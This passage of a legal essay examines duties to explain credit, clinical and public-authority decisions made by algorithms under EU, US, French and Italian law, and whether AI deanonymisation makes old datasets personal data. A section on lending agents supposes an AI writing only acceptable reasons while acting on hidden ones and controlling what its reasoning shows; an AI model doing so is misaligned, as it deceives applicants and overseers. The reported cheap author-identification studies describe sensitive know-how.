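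This is a good answer to a company that claims it can disclose nothing. Credit scoring also supports the view that opacity is often a choice, since SCHUFA moved to a score with twelve criteria. Górski reports research showing that banks tend to prefer simpler models that are accurate enough. A lender that chooses a more complex model could fairly be required to show that the gain in accuracy is worth the loss of explanation.

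But error rates don't explain an individual decision, which is what CK asked for. They can show that a model works badly for young applicants without showing why it refused a particular one. Regulators and courts can use them to judge the system, but a customer who wants to contest her own refusal needs information about her case. In Germany she may not get the error rates either, because the Federal Court of Justice held that the GDPR gives people no right to an explanation of how sound a scoring model is. The duty to explain therefore only partly covers error rates, the easiest information to provide about an opaque model.

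### The written reasoning of language models

A language model can explain a refusal in ordinary sentences, but that is not enough to solve the problem of intelligibility. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), a study of how language models explain denied requests, shows that the problem remains even when the decision follows from known rules and nothing about it is opaque. When a request fails for several independent reasons, an explanation can correctly name one of them, but fixing only that one does not change the outcome, as with the scorecard applicant who heard only about her missed payment.

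Explaining a decision is harder still when the language model makes it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a lender whose agent assesses loan applications might offer this text as the procedure "actually applied". The text is part of what the system did, and later steps can depend on it, but the model may also have relied on something it did not write down.

A 2026 study by Nguyen and colleagues, cited in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, found that the explanations language models write in ordinary language are mostly insufficient to account for the models' own output. Training could make this worse. If a lender rewarded its agent for writing only acceptable reasons, the agent might learn to leave the others out of its letters while still acting on them.

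More capable models may also be able to solve a problem without writing out every step, or to control what their written reasoning shows. That reasoning is still worth keeping as evidence, but a lender cannot assume it is complete.

In principle, researchers could check the text against the model's internal calculations. Sharkey and colleagues write that developers almost never understand the mechanisms their models have learned. In one case, a small network learned to do a simple form of addition using a method from wave analysis, and researchers worked out how only afterwards. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) adds that much of the research on these mechanisms uses small models and simplified tasks, and that most methods need direct access to the model's weights. A bank that rents a language model from another company usually doesn't have that access.

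The bank can still study how its agent behaves. It has a log of which documents the agent opened and which databases it searched. It can also run the agent again on the same application with one fact changed. Because an agent may decide differently each time, a single repeat proves little. Suppose the agent refuses the applicant in 18 of 20 runs with the missed payment on her record, and in 4 of 20 without it. That is good evidence that the missed payment mattered, whatever reasons the agent wrote down. The bank would also have to change several facts at once to find combined effects like the one in the new credit model.

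An explanation based on such tests could be short and understandable, and an expert could check it by repeating the tests. It would describe how the agent responds to different facts, not how it reasons. Whether that counts as the "procedure and principles actually applied" is unsettled, but the CJEU's suggestion about different data gives some support for the view that it does. The bank can run the tests only if it still has the application file, the agent's instructions and access to the same version of the model, which the provider may withdraw before the applicant asks for an explanation.

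## Duties to give reasons in US credit law and in French and Italian public law

The EU and German courts strengthened the duty to explain by deciding individual disputes, which is slow. More than five years passed between CK's first court victory and the CJEU's answer. A government agency can publish its reading of a statute without waiting for a dispute, but it can withdraw that reading just as quickly, as US credit law shows. French and Italian courts go beyond asking for a better explanation and reject certain official decisions made by systems that nobody can explain.

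### "Specific reasons" for refusing credit

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits discrimination in lending. In 1976 Congress amended it so that lenders also must give reasons when they refuse credit, close an account or make its terms worse. The lender must send the customer a written statement of the "specific reasons" for the decision or tell her how to get one. Regulation B, which implements the Act, adds that the lender must name the principal reasons, and that it is not enough to say she failed the lender's internal standards or scored too low.

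The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is the main federal agency that administers ECOA. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) collects the purposes that a Senate report and two appeal courts attributed to the duty to give reasons. The duty is meant to discourage lenders from discriminating, because they know they must explain their decisions, and to help customers improve their credit or correct mistakes. It can discourage discrimination even if the customer never reads the lender's letter. Unlike the GDPR, ECOA gives the customer no right to contest the decision and have a person review it.

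The American duty also avoids the European disputes about "solely" automated decisions, because it covers every refusal. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official commentary on Regulation B, explains which reasons a lender must give when it uses both credit scoring and a loan officer. If the applicant fails the credit scoring, the reasons must come from the factors in the score. If she passes but a loan officer then refuses her, they must come from what the officer reviewed. If her score is neither a pass nor a fail and the officer refuses her, they must come from both.

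A lender must also state its own reason, such as overdue debts. It can't just tell the customer that it used a credit report or refer her to a credit bureau for the reason. A separate statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires the lender to disclose any credit score it used and usually up to four key factors that lowered it. According to the commentary, listing those factors doesn't replace stating the lender's own reasons.

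The duty covers many decisions but requires little detail. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, but the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it may write "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence". The commentary does not require a specific number of reasons but advises that giving more than four is unlikely to help.

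### Choosing reasons from a scorecard

An applicant may fall short on many factors, so the lender needs a way to pick the principal ones. The CFPB describes two acceptable methods, both of which select the factors on which her points fall furthest below an average. The first uses the average for applicants who just passed, and the second uses the average for all applicants.

Suppose the scorecard also adds or subtracts points for other facts, such as how long someone has held a job, and that the applicant who lost 55 points for a short credit history and 65 for a missed payment is about average on those. One in five applicants has a short credit history, both overall and among those who narrowly passed. One in five applicants overall has missed a payment, but two in five of those who narrowly passed have, because their points for other facts made up for the missed payment.

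| | Short credit history | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Her points | −55 | −65 |
| Average of those who just passed | −11 | −26 |
| Her shortfall by the first method | 44 | 39 |
| Average of all applicants | −11 | −13 |
| Her shortfall by the second method | 44 | 52 |

The first method puts her credit history at the top and the second puts her missed payment there. Both answers are lawful. Naming both factors in the letter avoids the problem here, but with a twenty-item scorecard the choice of method can determine which reasons the letter includes.

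The applicant would receive reasons such as "length of credit history" and "payment record", which is roughly what a British or French company had to tell people under the 1995 Directive. She would not be told the points or the pass mark.

The methods also assume that each factor has its own score, which is true of a scorecard but not of most machine-learned models. The lender may use any other method whose results are "substantially similar", but such a model has no factor scores to compare those results with. Feature attribution can produce scores for each factor, and the lender then has to choose the comparison group, much as the commentary allows for a scorecard. This fits Birnhack's argument that a law that names no technology still relies on assumptions about one.

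The American duty nevertheless holds up fairly well when a lender replaces its scorecard with a machine-learned model, partly because it never required much. The letter loses less than a European explanation would. The model in the earlier example penalised the same two facts as the scorecard, mostly in combination, so a letter naming both would still be accurate. The applicant had to fix both problems under the scorecard and would need to fix only one under the model, but neither letter would tell her so.

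### The CFPB's circulars on complex algorithms

In July 2020 the CFPB addressed AI lending models in a blog post, *Providing adverse action notices when using AI/ML models*. The agency wrote that the existing rules had "built-in flexibility" compatible with AI, according to the Reg Report's *CFPB ponders fit between AI and adverse action notices under ECOA* (2020). The post cites a comment on those rules under which a lender must disclose the true reason for a refusal, such as "age of automobile", even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear. The CFPB thought this latitude could help lenders whose models relied on unexpected relationships, provided they knew the "variables and key reasons".

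Circular 2022-03 dealt with lenders who do not know the reasons for their own decisions. The CFPB held that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents the lender from giving specific and accurate reasons. A lender's failure to understand its own methods is no defence. The circular quoted the same comment about the age of a car, this time to stress that the lender had to disclose the actual reason.

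In a footnote, the CFPB discusses software that explains a model after the fact. Such explanations only approximate the model, so the lender must be able to check their accuracy, which the CFPB warned may be impossible for less interpretable models. It did not say how accurate an approximation must be. The practical reach of the prohibition depends on that standard, because almost any lender can use attribution software to produce a list of factors, but few could prove that the list is complete.

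The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) covers the content of the letters. Regulation B comes with sample forms on which a lender can tick common reasons, but many algorithms now use data that these forms do not mention. The CFPB said that a lender may not tick the closest box if it is inaccurate. If an algorithm refuses someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an acceptable reason, even if the lender regards her profession as a sign of future income. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops, "purchasing history" is probably too vague, and the lender would likely have to name the type of shop, its location or the goods she bought.

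This goes beyond what an honest scorecard letter contained, but under the test for drift, the CFPB does not appear to have changed the legal standard. A lender that kept its scorecard and described its factors correctly owed its customers nothing more after 2022 than before. The commentary already required accurate reasons, and Regulation B already warned against ticking the closest box. The shift was in how the standard applies, and its result is unusual. Once the technology is complex enough, the same duty makes the lender's use of the model unlawful instead of requiring a longer letter.

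### What survived the 2025 withdrawal

On 12 May 2025, under new leadership, the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, including both circulars (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final", because the agency was still reviewing which documents to keep.

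According to an analysis by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy organisation, the CFPB withdrew the documents without criticising any particular interpretation (NCLC, 2025). The CFPB explained that it would issue guidance only to reduce the burden on companies, that it was leaving more enforcement to others, and that companies' reliance on the old documents was not a concern. It did not intend to prioritise enforcing the old documents until it finished its review.

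The statute, Regulation B's duty to give reasons and the official commentary remained in force. NCLC points out that the CFPB adopted the regulation and commentary after public consultation and cannot easily withdraw them, whereas a new director could restore the circulars as quickly as the last one removed them. NCLC represents consumers' interests and wants lawyers to keep using the circulars' reasoning, but it is right about their legal status. The CFPB itself wrote in 2023 that its circulars impose no legal requirements and create no enforceable rights.

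A refused customer is therefore entitled to the same letter as before, but the likelihood that the CFPB will act if the letter is wrong has changed. State attorneys general, banking regulators and other federal agencies can still enforce lending laws, and customers can sue under ECOA. But a customer whose letter gives "insufficient projected income" as the reason cannot easily find out that the real reason was her profession, and she would have to suspect this before she could sue over it. An agency, by contrast, can inspect the lender's model.

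In April 2026 the CFPB also amended Regulation B. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) lists three main changes, none of which concerns the duty to give reasons. The most relevant change removes all references to the "effects test", under which a practice could be discriminatory because of its results even if the lender intended no discrimination. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026. The National Fair Housing Alliance has challenged it in court (*Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2026), and Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will agree with the agency.

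This could weaken the duty to give reasons even if its wording stays the same. Suppose a lender truthfully writes to an applicant that her profession counted against her, and most people in that profession are women. Under the effects test, she might have used the letter to start a discrimination claim. If courts accept the new rule, she would have to show that the lender meant to discriminate, and the letter doesn't help her do that. Congress wanted the duty to discourage discrimination, but giving accurate reasons discourages less of it when fewer kinds of discrimination are unlawful.

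### Courts after *Loper Bright*

A court deciding now whether a lender may use an opaque model will give the agency's opinion less weight than it might once have. Under the Supreme Court's 1984 *Chevron* decision, US courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, even if the judges would have read it differently. The Supreme Court ended this practice in 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges must now decide for themselves which reading of a statute is best.

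The Supreme Court still allows judges to "seek aid from the interpretations of those responsible for implementing particular statutes", in a passage that NCLC quotes from a CFPB publication of January 2025. How much an interpretation counts depends on how well the agency has argued it. The withdrawal of the circulars therefore matters less than it seems, because a judge who finds their reasoning convincing can still adopt it. The circulars do carry less weight now that the agency no longer supports them, although it never said they were wrong.

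*Loper Bright* changed less for the circulars than for formal regulations, because *Chevron* deference mostly went to rules with the force of law, which the circulars never had. The decision may also affect Regulation B less than its status as a formal regulation suggests, because Congress expressly told the agency to write regulations to carry out ECOA's purposes. The Supreme Court accepted that statutes can give agencies such discretion. Judges then check whether the agency stayed within its limits.

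*Loper Bright* also limits how American statutes can drift more generally. Under *Chevron*, an agency could adopt one reasonable reading and later replace it with another, and courts could accept both. The Supreme Court now insists that a statute has a single best meaning, fixed when Congress enacted it. That rules out reinterpretation, at least officially, since a court that departs from an earlier reading will say it is correcting a mistake. A shift of application is still possible. In *Wisconsin Central v. United States* (2018), which *Loper Bright* cites for the fixed-meaning principle, the Court gave the example of "money", which always means a medium of exchange, although what serves as one can change.

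Courts that take this approach should accept the CFPB's main conclusion from 2022. Under the statute, a statement of reasons is adequate only if it contains the specific reasons, and there is no exception for lenders who do not know theirs. It is harder to decide when an approximate explanation is accurate enough, and the phrase "specific reasons" gives judges little guidance. Courts may disagree about this for years, whereas under the circulars lenders at least knew the regulator's view.

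### Clinical software and the doctor's "independent review"

US medical law uses explanation differently, as a condition of an exemption. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if it diagnoses or treats disease. In 2016 Congress exempted some programs that advise doctors and other health professionals. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the agency's current guidance, sets out the four statutory conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or certain signals, must work with medical information, and must support a professional's decision. It must also be intended to enable the professional to "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

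A developer that cannot explain its software can still sell it, but must follow the rules for medical devices, which can include FDA review before sale. The law thus encourages explanation without prohibiting opaque systems, a milder approach than the CFPB took in its circulars. Explanations are also more useful to a doctor than to a loan applicant, because a doctor can judge a medical argument.

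It is less clear what she has to be able to review. The "basis" of a recommendation could be the medical grounds for it, such as the patient's symptoms and a treatment guideline. A doctor can examine those regardless of how the software works, and a language model could list them very well. The basis could also be how the software reached its recommendation, which she could not check in a large model. The FDA has asked for some of both. In 2022 and again in 2026, it recommended describing the program's inputs and underlying algorithm in plain language.

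The 2022 and 2026 versions of the guidance differ in how much detail they expect. According to Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, developers found the 2022 disclosure requirements virtually impossible to meet, particularly if they wanted to protect proprietary information. In the version of 6 January 2026, the FDA suggests a "summary of the general approach" at a level of detail suited to the user. It also wants developers to avoid "information overload" by putting the information most relevant to the decision first. Gonzalez and Newberger, both lawyers, think companies with complex algorithms can now disclose less.

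Under the test for drift, this is a reinterpretation that lowers the standard. The statute has not changed, and even a developer whose simple program worked the same way in both years could describe it more briefly in 2026. A fair argument for the change is that a doctor with ten minutes per patient will not read a long technical description. The CJEU also wanted short explanations, but it still required them to cover the individual result. A summary of the general approach need not tell a doctor why the software recommended something for a particular patient.

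The FDA also changed its treatment of software that gives a single answer. In 2022 it held that software that gives a risk score for a specific disease, or one selected answer instead of a list of options, did not meet the condition about supporting a professional's decision. Under the 2026 guidance, a specific diagnostic "output or directive" still fails that condition, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One example is a program that predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA would still oversee the same program if it predicted an event within the next 24 hours, or if it used genetic data without an established connection to the recommendation.

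Gonzalez and Newberger observe that the result for developers is the same as if the FDA had changed its reading, except that the agency can change its mind more easily. The FDA issued the new text without first inviting public comment, which they call unusual for changes of this size, and replaced that text on 29 January, just over three weeks later. The FDA's page *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) lists the January 2026 guidance as final.

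Lawyers disagree about how far the revision goes. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) argues that the revision keeps many existing policies and is not a fundamental deregulatory shift. This is true of the framework, since the four conditions remain and software for urgent decisions still falls outside the exemption. But the change may determine whether a developer's risk-score product needs FDA authorisation.

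Better software may also defeat the purpose of the "independent review" condition. The more often a program is right, the less reason a busy doctor has to check it, as with the employee who approves an AI agent's loan decisions. The FDA takes account of this tendency, called automation bias, by considering how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is. But the statutory condition depends on what the developer intends the software to enable, so a developer can meet it by providing a good summary even if no doctor opens it.

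### France: no decision by a system that rewrites its own rules

French law has the oldest duty to explain automated reasoning, and since 2018 it has had one of the strictest limits on automated decisions by public authorities. That year, parliament adapted the 1978 data protection act to the GDPR and allowed authorities to make more individual decisions solely by algorithm. A group of senators challenged the bill before the Constitutional Council, which can review statutes before they take effect. They objected that authorities would hand their rule-making power to algorithms, including ones that could change their own rules.

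In Decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018, the Council upheld the provision. The act required the authority to keep control of the algorithm and its development, so that it could explain to the person, "in detail and in an intelligible form", how it had applied the algorithm to her. From this requirement, the Council concluded that an authority may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise the rules it applies without the authority's control and approval.

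The Council thus turned a duty to explain into a condition for using the system. The CFPB reasoned similarly four years later, but its conclusion was official guidance for less than three years. No minister can withdraw the French limit, because it comes from a constitutional court whose decisions bind all public authorities.

A French authority also may not base a decision solely on an algorithm if it cannot disclose how the algorithm works without harming a protected secret or interest. In the German SCHUFA case of 2014, by contrast, the trade secret limited what the customer could learn. The French authority may not use sensitive data, such as health data, in decisions based solely on an algorithm, and anyone who appeals to it has a right to a new decision that does not rest on the algorithm alone.

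A French decree of 2017 entitles a person to unusually concrete information. On request, the authority must tell her how far the algorithm contributed to the decision, which data it processed and where they came from, and which operations it carried out. It must also disclose the parameters and, where applicable, their weights, as applied to her situation. The CJEU did not decide whether the GDPR requires this last disclosure. A benefits office that used our scorecard would have to disclose the 55 and 65 points.

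Many machine-learned models may fall outside the Council's limit because they do not revise their own rules in use. A developer trains and tests them, then fixes their weights. An authority could approve such a model and argue that the model does not rewrite its rules, even though nobody can follow its calculations. The authority would still have a general duty to explain the result in detail, and that duty, rather than the specific prohibition, would have to limit the use of such models. A language-model agent with fixed weights may also keep notes on earlier cases and treat later applicants differently because of them. It is debatable whether such an agent has revised the rules it applies, and the answer may depend on whether an official approves the notes.

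Later decisions confirm that the Council does not object to machine learning as such, and that human involvement affects how it rules. Decision 2020-834 QPC of April 2020 concerned Parcoursup, the national platform for university admissions. Many universities used software to help rank applicants, and the law exempted them from some of the usual disclosure requirements. A students' union challenged the exemption. The Council accepted it, partly because a committee had to assess each application and could not rely on an algorithm alone. But it required universities to publish, after the admissions round, the criteria they had used and the extent to which they had used algorithms.

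In Decision 2023-850 DC of May 2023, the Council approved a trial, introduced for the Paris Olympics, of software that scans security camera footage for dangerous events. The statute allowed systems that had learned from data, but they could only alert staff and could not make decisions about individuals. The Council also stressed that people would remain in control of how the systems developed. Together, the two decisions leave authorities considerable freedom to use opaque software for advice, because the strict rule applies only when the software decides alone.

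### Italy: an algorithm people can know

The Italian rules come from disputes over teacher assignments. After a school reform in 2015, the education ministry used a program to assign thousands of teachers to posts. Some got posts in distant provinces, or in types of school they had not asked for, and nobody explained why. The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, ruled for a group of them on 8 April 2019 (judgment 2270).

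The court did not object to automation, which it thought well suited to large numbers of routine decisions. But it regarded the algorithm as an administrative rule written in mathematical form. Citizens and courts must therefore be able to know it as they know other rules, including who wrote it, how they developed it, which data they considered relevant, what priorities they set and how it reaches a decision. The ministry must also explain the formula in terms of the legal rule behind it. If a court cannot review how the program reached its result, the decision is unlawful.

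In three further judgments of 13 December 2019 (8472, 8473 and 8474), the Council of State summarised its position in three principles. People must be able to know and understand the algorithm, a human must be able to check and overrule it, and it must not discriminate. The judges drew on the GDPR, including its phrase "the logic involved". They also dismissed the software companies' interest in secrecy, reasoning that a company that supplies a tool for exercising public power accepts the transparency that comes with it.

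A program that matches teachers with posts follows instructions that someone wrote down, so the ministry could have produced the rule. As in the leading credit cases, the teachers' problem was missing information, not a model that nobody could understand. The April judgment does mention deep learning (the training of large neural networks) and calls for regular tests and updates when it is used. It also requires the rule to provide a defined solution for every possible case, even the least likely. Hart thought no lawmaker could do that. A trained model gives an answer in every case, but officials did not choose those answers in advance, so it is hard to say what legal rule they could translate the model into.

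In November 2021 (judgment 7891), the Council of State distinguished algorithms from AI systems that use machine learning, in a dispute about pacemakers. A hospital purchaser had offered points for devices with a certain "algorithm", and the lower court had taken this to mean some form of AI. The Council of State rejected that reading. It held that an algorithm is simply a finite series of instructions, whereas an AI system with machine learning develops new criteria from data, so the word "algorithm" still did not require AI. The court did not say how the 2019 principles apply to a system that develops its own criteria.

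The legislature has since adopted all three principles in Article 30 of the 2023 public procurement code, which defines the first as a right to know that an automated decision is taking place and to receive meaningful information about the logic used. The phrase "meaningful information about the logic" comes from the GDPR, and the Italian courts had already given it a stricter meaning for public authorities. Under a 2025 law on AI, public bodies may use AI only to support decisions for which a person remains responsible.

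### The costs of guidance and exclusion

Neither ECOA nor the GDPR states what should happen when a company has an accurate model but no accurate explanation of its decisions. The CFPB and the French Constitutional Council both filled this gap by holding that the system may not make the decision. That answer can hurt the people it is meant to protect. In the credit example, only the machine-learned model accepted borrowers with just one of the two problems, who usually repaid. If the law forced the lender back to the scorecard, these borrowers would be refused loans, though they would get a clear explanation.

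That is a reason to ask how much accuracy the simpler system loses, not to drop the duty. The argument is also weaker when the duty falls on a public authority. A bank may choose its own lending criteria within the law, but a benefits office has to apply the criteria that the legislature set. If nobody can tell which criteria its software applied, nobody can tell whether the office obeyed the law. The French and Italian rules rest on the requirement to apply legislated criteria and do not transfer easily to private lending.

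Barring opaque systems from deciding alone also gives authorities a reason to add a human who changes nothing. In France, an official's approval can exempt an opaque system from the strict rule, although a person affected can still ask how the algorithm contributed to the decision. The duty to give reasons in US credit law applies whether a person or a machine decides, so adding a human does not avoid it.

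An advantage of guidance is that an agency can correct it. If the FDA asked for too much detail in 2022, the mistake affected developers for a little over three years, whereas a constitutional ruling might have bound them for decades. But a lender that paid for a more explainable model because of the CFPB's 2022 circular, since withdrawn, now competes with lenders that did not. If the agency restores the circular under its next director, those other lenders may have to replace models they are buying today. A lawyer advising them would do better to start from the words "specific reasons", which have been in force since the 1970s, than from the current guidance.

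## Standards that refer to the technology of the day

Some legal standards refer to technology, unlike the phrases "specific reasons" and "logic involved". Some of these standards require whatever precautions current knowledge makes possible, and others apply only if current tools can do a certain thing. Their requirements change with technology, even if no court or agency changes the legal test.

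### The Kalkar decision

Under Germany's Atomic Energy Act, a nuclear plant could get a licence only if its operator took "every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". In 1972 the authorities issued a first partial permit for a plant at Kalkar with a fast breeder, a reactor that produces plutonium as it runs. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. A higher administrative court thought parliament had to set more concrete criteria for such a dangerous technology and referred the question to the Federal Constitutional Court.

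In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the German Federal Constitutional Court upheld the Act. It described three ways in which a legislature can tie safety law to technology:

- **Generally recognised technical rules.** Officials only have to find out what most practising engineers accept, but the law lags behind new technology.
- **The state of the art.** A technique can be required before engineers generally accept it, which makes the facts harder for officials and judges to establish.
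- **The state of science and technology.** This is the wording of the Atomic Energy Act, and it ties the law most closely to new knowledge.

Suppose researchers discover that a common type of cooling pipe can crack under radiation. If the law refers to generally recognised rules, an operator may keep using the pipe until most engineers agree it needs replacing. If the law requires the state of the art, the operator must fit a better pipe once engineers have developed one, even if few plants have tried it. If the law refers to scientific knowledge, the authority may have to refuse a licence on the discovery alone, even though nobody yet makes a pipe that solves the problem.

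The court thought that detailed rules, if parliament could write them at all, would hold back technical development and the protection of people's rights. It said such rules would be a "regression at the expense of safety", whereas open wording gave "dynamic protection of fundamental rights". A fixed list of approved pipes would have protected the farmer only as well as parliament knew how to when it wrote the list.

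The court accepted that open wording makes the law less certain and leaves agencies and judges to fill in what parliament left out. It considered the executive better equipped than parliament to keep adjusting safety measures. Parliament still had to make the basic decision to allow nuclear power, and might have to reconsider it if circumstances changed.

By the test for drift, the result is a shift of application that the legislature planned. The plan relies on an expert authority that examines each plant before it runs. Some AI Act definitions also refer to current technology, because they compare a model with the most advanced ones. EU data protection law does too, but usually no authority examines a dataset before someone publishes it.

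### When a person is identifiable

EU data protection law applies only to personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person. If nobody can identify the people in a dataset, the GDPR's duties, including the duty to explain, do not apply to it. Under the recital that explains identifiability, one has to consider all the means of identification "reasonably likely to be used" by the controller or by someone else. Relevant factors include cost, time and "the available technology at the time of the processing and technological developments".

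The CJEU applied this idea in *Patrick Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2016). Breyer objected to German government websites storing visitors' dynamic IP addresses, numbers that an internet provider assigns to a connection and later changes. Only the provider could match an address with a customer's name. The court held that the addresses were personal data for the website operator if it had legal means of using the provider's information to identify the visitor. The Society for Computers and Law's commentary *Breyer* explains that such means were available after a cyberattack.

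The court also said that data are not personal if the risk of identification is insignificant, either because the law prohibits identification or because it would take "a disproportionate effort in terms of time, cost and man-power". A better tool can reduce each of these three.

The second major case concerned written opinions. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had invited former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular to comment on whether they should get compensation. It sent 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Each comment carried a random code instead of a name, and only the SRB could match the codes with people. Lawyers call this pseudonymisation. Some participants complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority for EU institutions, that the SRB had not told them it would share their comments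 with Deloitte.

The EDPS and the EDPB argued that coded data remain personal for everyone as long as somebody holds the key. Otherwise, an organisation could remove data from the law's protection by passing them to a company without the key. Lewis Silkin's *It's nothing personal* (2025) describes their view as the long-standing orthodox reading of earlier EU case law. The SRB, supported by the Commission, replied that the answer depends on whether each holder can identify the people in the data.

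In *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), the CJEU agreed with the SRB that comments which were personal data for the SRB were not necessarily personal data for Deloitte. That depended on whether Deloitte could in fact identify the people who wrote them, including by cross-checking the comments with other information. If a controller passes data to someone who has reasonable means of identifying the people concerned, the data are personal for both the controller and the recipient.

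The SRB still lost the appeal. As Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) explains, the CJEU held that the duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on the controller's position when it collects the data, and the SRB knew who those people were.

The judgment reinterprets the law more narrowly than the regulators do, because a coded file can now be anonymous for Deloitte. New technology tends to widen the law's scope, since the test depends on what Deloitte is able to do. The comments were free text, and the court considered a personal opinion "necessarily closely linked" to its author. Removing the name protects the author only if nobody can recognise her from what she wrote.

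### What language models can identify

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested how well language-model agents with web access can identify the people behind anonymised online profiles. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, so the correct answers were known. They summarised each user's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and asked an agent to find the person. The agent correctly identified 226 of the 338 users (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

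These users had not tried to hide, so most pseudonymous accounts would be harder to identify. The researchers also tested the agent on published interviews with 125 scientists, which the AI company Anthropic had partly redacted to protect the scientists. The agent tried to identify the 33 who had discussed their past research and named nine, although the researchers had to judge for themselves whether the matches were right.

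Lermen and colleagues then compared language models with an older method for linking Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles, allowing no more than one wrong match in a hundred. The older method found 0.1% of the links and the language models found 45.1%. Linking accounts across film forums on Reddit was much harder, and the models found only 2.8%. The researchers point out that the models use clues a skilled investigator would also notice. The main change is in the cost, which is one of the factors in the legal test.

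Models can now identify some authors without searching the web. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (*Frontier models need only one text*, 2026) gave models a single text, without tools or a list of candidates, and asked who wrote it. Their largest collection was 15,136 peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. The reviews and their authors' names had never been public, so a model could not have memorised the answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of them. On a sample of 2,000 reviews, giving it the conference's public list of reviewers raised its accuracy from 55% to 76%.

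The success rate depends heavily on how much the author has published. On recent Reddit comments, Claude Fable 5.2 found the right username 31% of the time overall, 69% for people with more than 500 posts in the same forum over a year, and 2% for people with none. The model's stated confidence also helps predict whether its answer is right. On public texts, answers it gave at least 25% confidence were right 87% of the time.

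Authors can ask an AI model to rewrite their text, but this protects them only partly. In one set of private reviews, rewriting reduced the accuracy of two other models from about 41% to 15%, and it helped less on Reddit. The attack is cheap. The researchers recorded about $2,700 in costs for identifying human authors across 18,677 texts, or about 15 cents per text for all the models together, though their records leave out some runs.

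### One dataset, judged twice

Suppose that in 2019 a professional association asked 1,000 members about their working conditions. It deleted their names, destroyed the only key linking them to their written answers, and published the answers. An investigator trying to identify the members might have spent five hours on each answer at $50 an hour, or $250,000 for the whole file, with little prospect of success. That effort looks disproportionate, so the file was probably anonymous and outside the GDPR.

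In 2026 anyone can give the answers to a language model. At 15 cents each, this costs $150, and even an agent that searches the web for $4 per person would cost only $4,000. Suppose that 100 of the members write a great deal online and the other 900 write almost nothing. If the rates for Reddit applied here, the model would name:

100 × 69% + 900 × 2% = 69 + 18 = 87 people.

The 2% comes from only 47 comments, so the 18 is very uncertain. But most of the active members have become identifiable, so their answers are now very likely personal data. This is a shift of application, because the text and the legal test have not changed, and without the new tools a court would still treat the file as anonymous.

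The association did not necessarily break the law in 2019, because the test refers to the technology available at the time of the processing. But it is still processing the data by keeping the file on its website, so it now needs a legal basis and may have to inform the people whose names it deleted. In the SRB case, the CJEU reasoned that such duties cannot fall on an organisation that is "in no way in a position" to identify anyone. The association could now identify some of its members, but only by using the same tool.

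The association might object that a tool's being cheap does not make anyone likely to use it. Most readers have no reason to unmask the members, and doing so may be illegal, which the CJEU treats as a reason to consider the risk insignificant. This argument is strong when the data goes to a company like Deloitte, which works under a contract and has a reputation to lose. It is much weaker when anyone can download the file, since a manager who wants to know which employee complained needs only a few cents and a short prompt. The association could also point out that the model is often wrong. The CJEU's tests of cost and effort do not establish how reliable a guess must be to count as identification.

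The example also shows a limit to the "dynamic protection" that the German court praised. An authority can order a nuclear operator to fit better pipes. The association, however, can take down its file but cannot recall the copies that others have downloaded, so the law's protection may come too late for the people in old datasets.

### The proposal to change the definition

In the Digital Omnibus, the package that would also rewrite Article 22, the Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that data would have been personal for an organisation only if that organisation could use them to identify someone by means it was reasonably likely to use. It would not have been enough that someone else, such as a later recipient, might be able to identify the person.

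The Commission had taken a similar position in the SRB case, and the court's reasoning there can be used to argue for the proposal. A company cannot inform people or answer their requests if it can't tell whose data it holds. If the definition depends on the holder, a company can also assess its obligations without investigating what everyone else knows.

The EDPB and the EDPS opposed the change in a joint opinion. The head of the EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". The provision on later recipients supports that criticism, because the CJEU had held that passing data to someone who can identify the people it relates to may make the data personal for the sender too.

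The member states' governments sided with the regulators. The Council announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to White, the position keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation. The European Parliament still had to agree on its own position before negotiations could begin, so the existing definition continues to apply.

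The choice between the definitions may matter less for free text than the dispute suggests, because a company with access to a good language model may be able to identify the author itself, which would make the text personal data under either definition. The choice matters more for data such as a table of coded electricity readings, which may reveal a customer's identity only to the supplier that holds the key.

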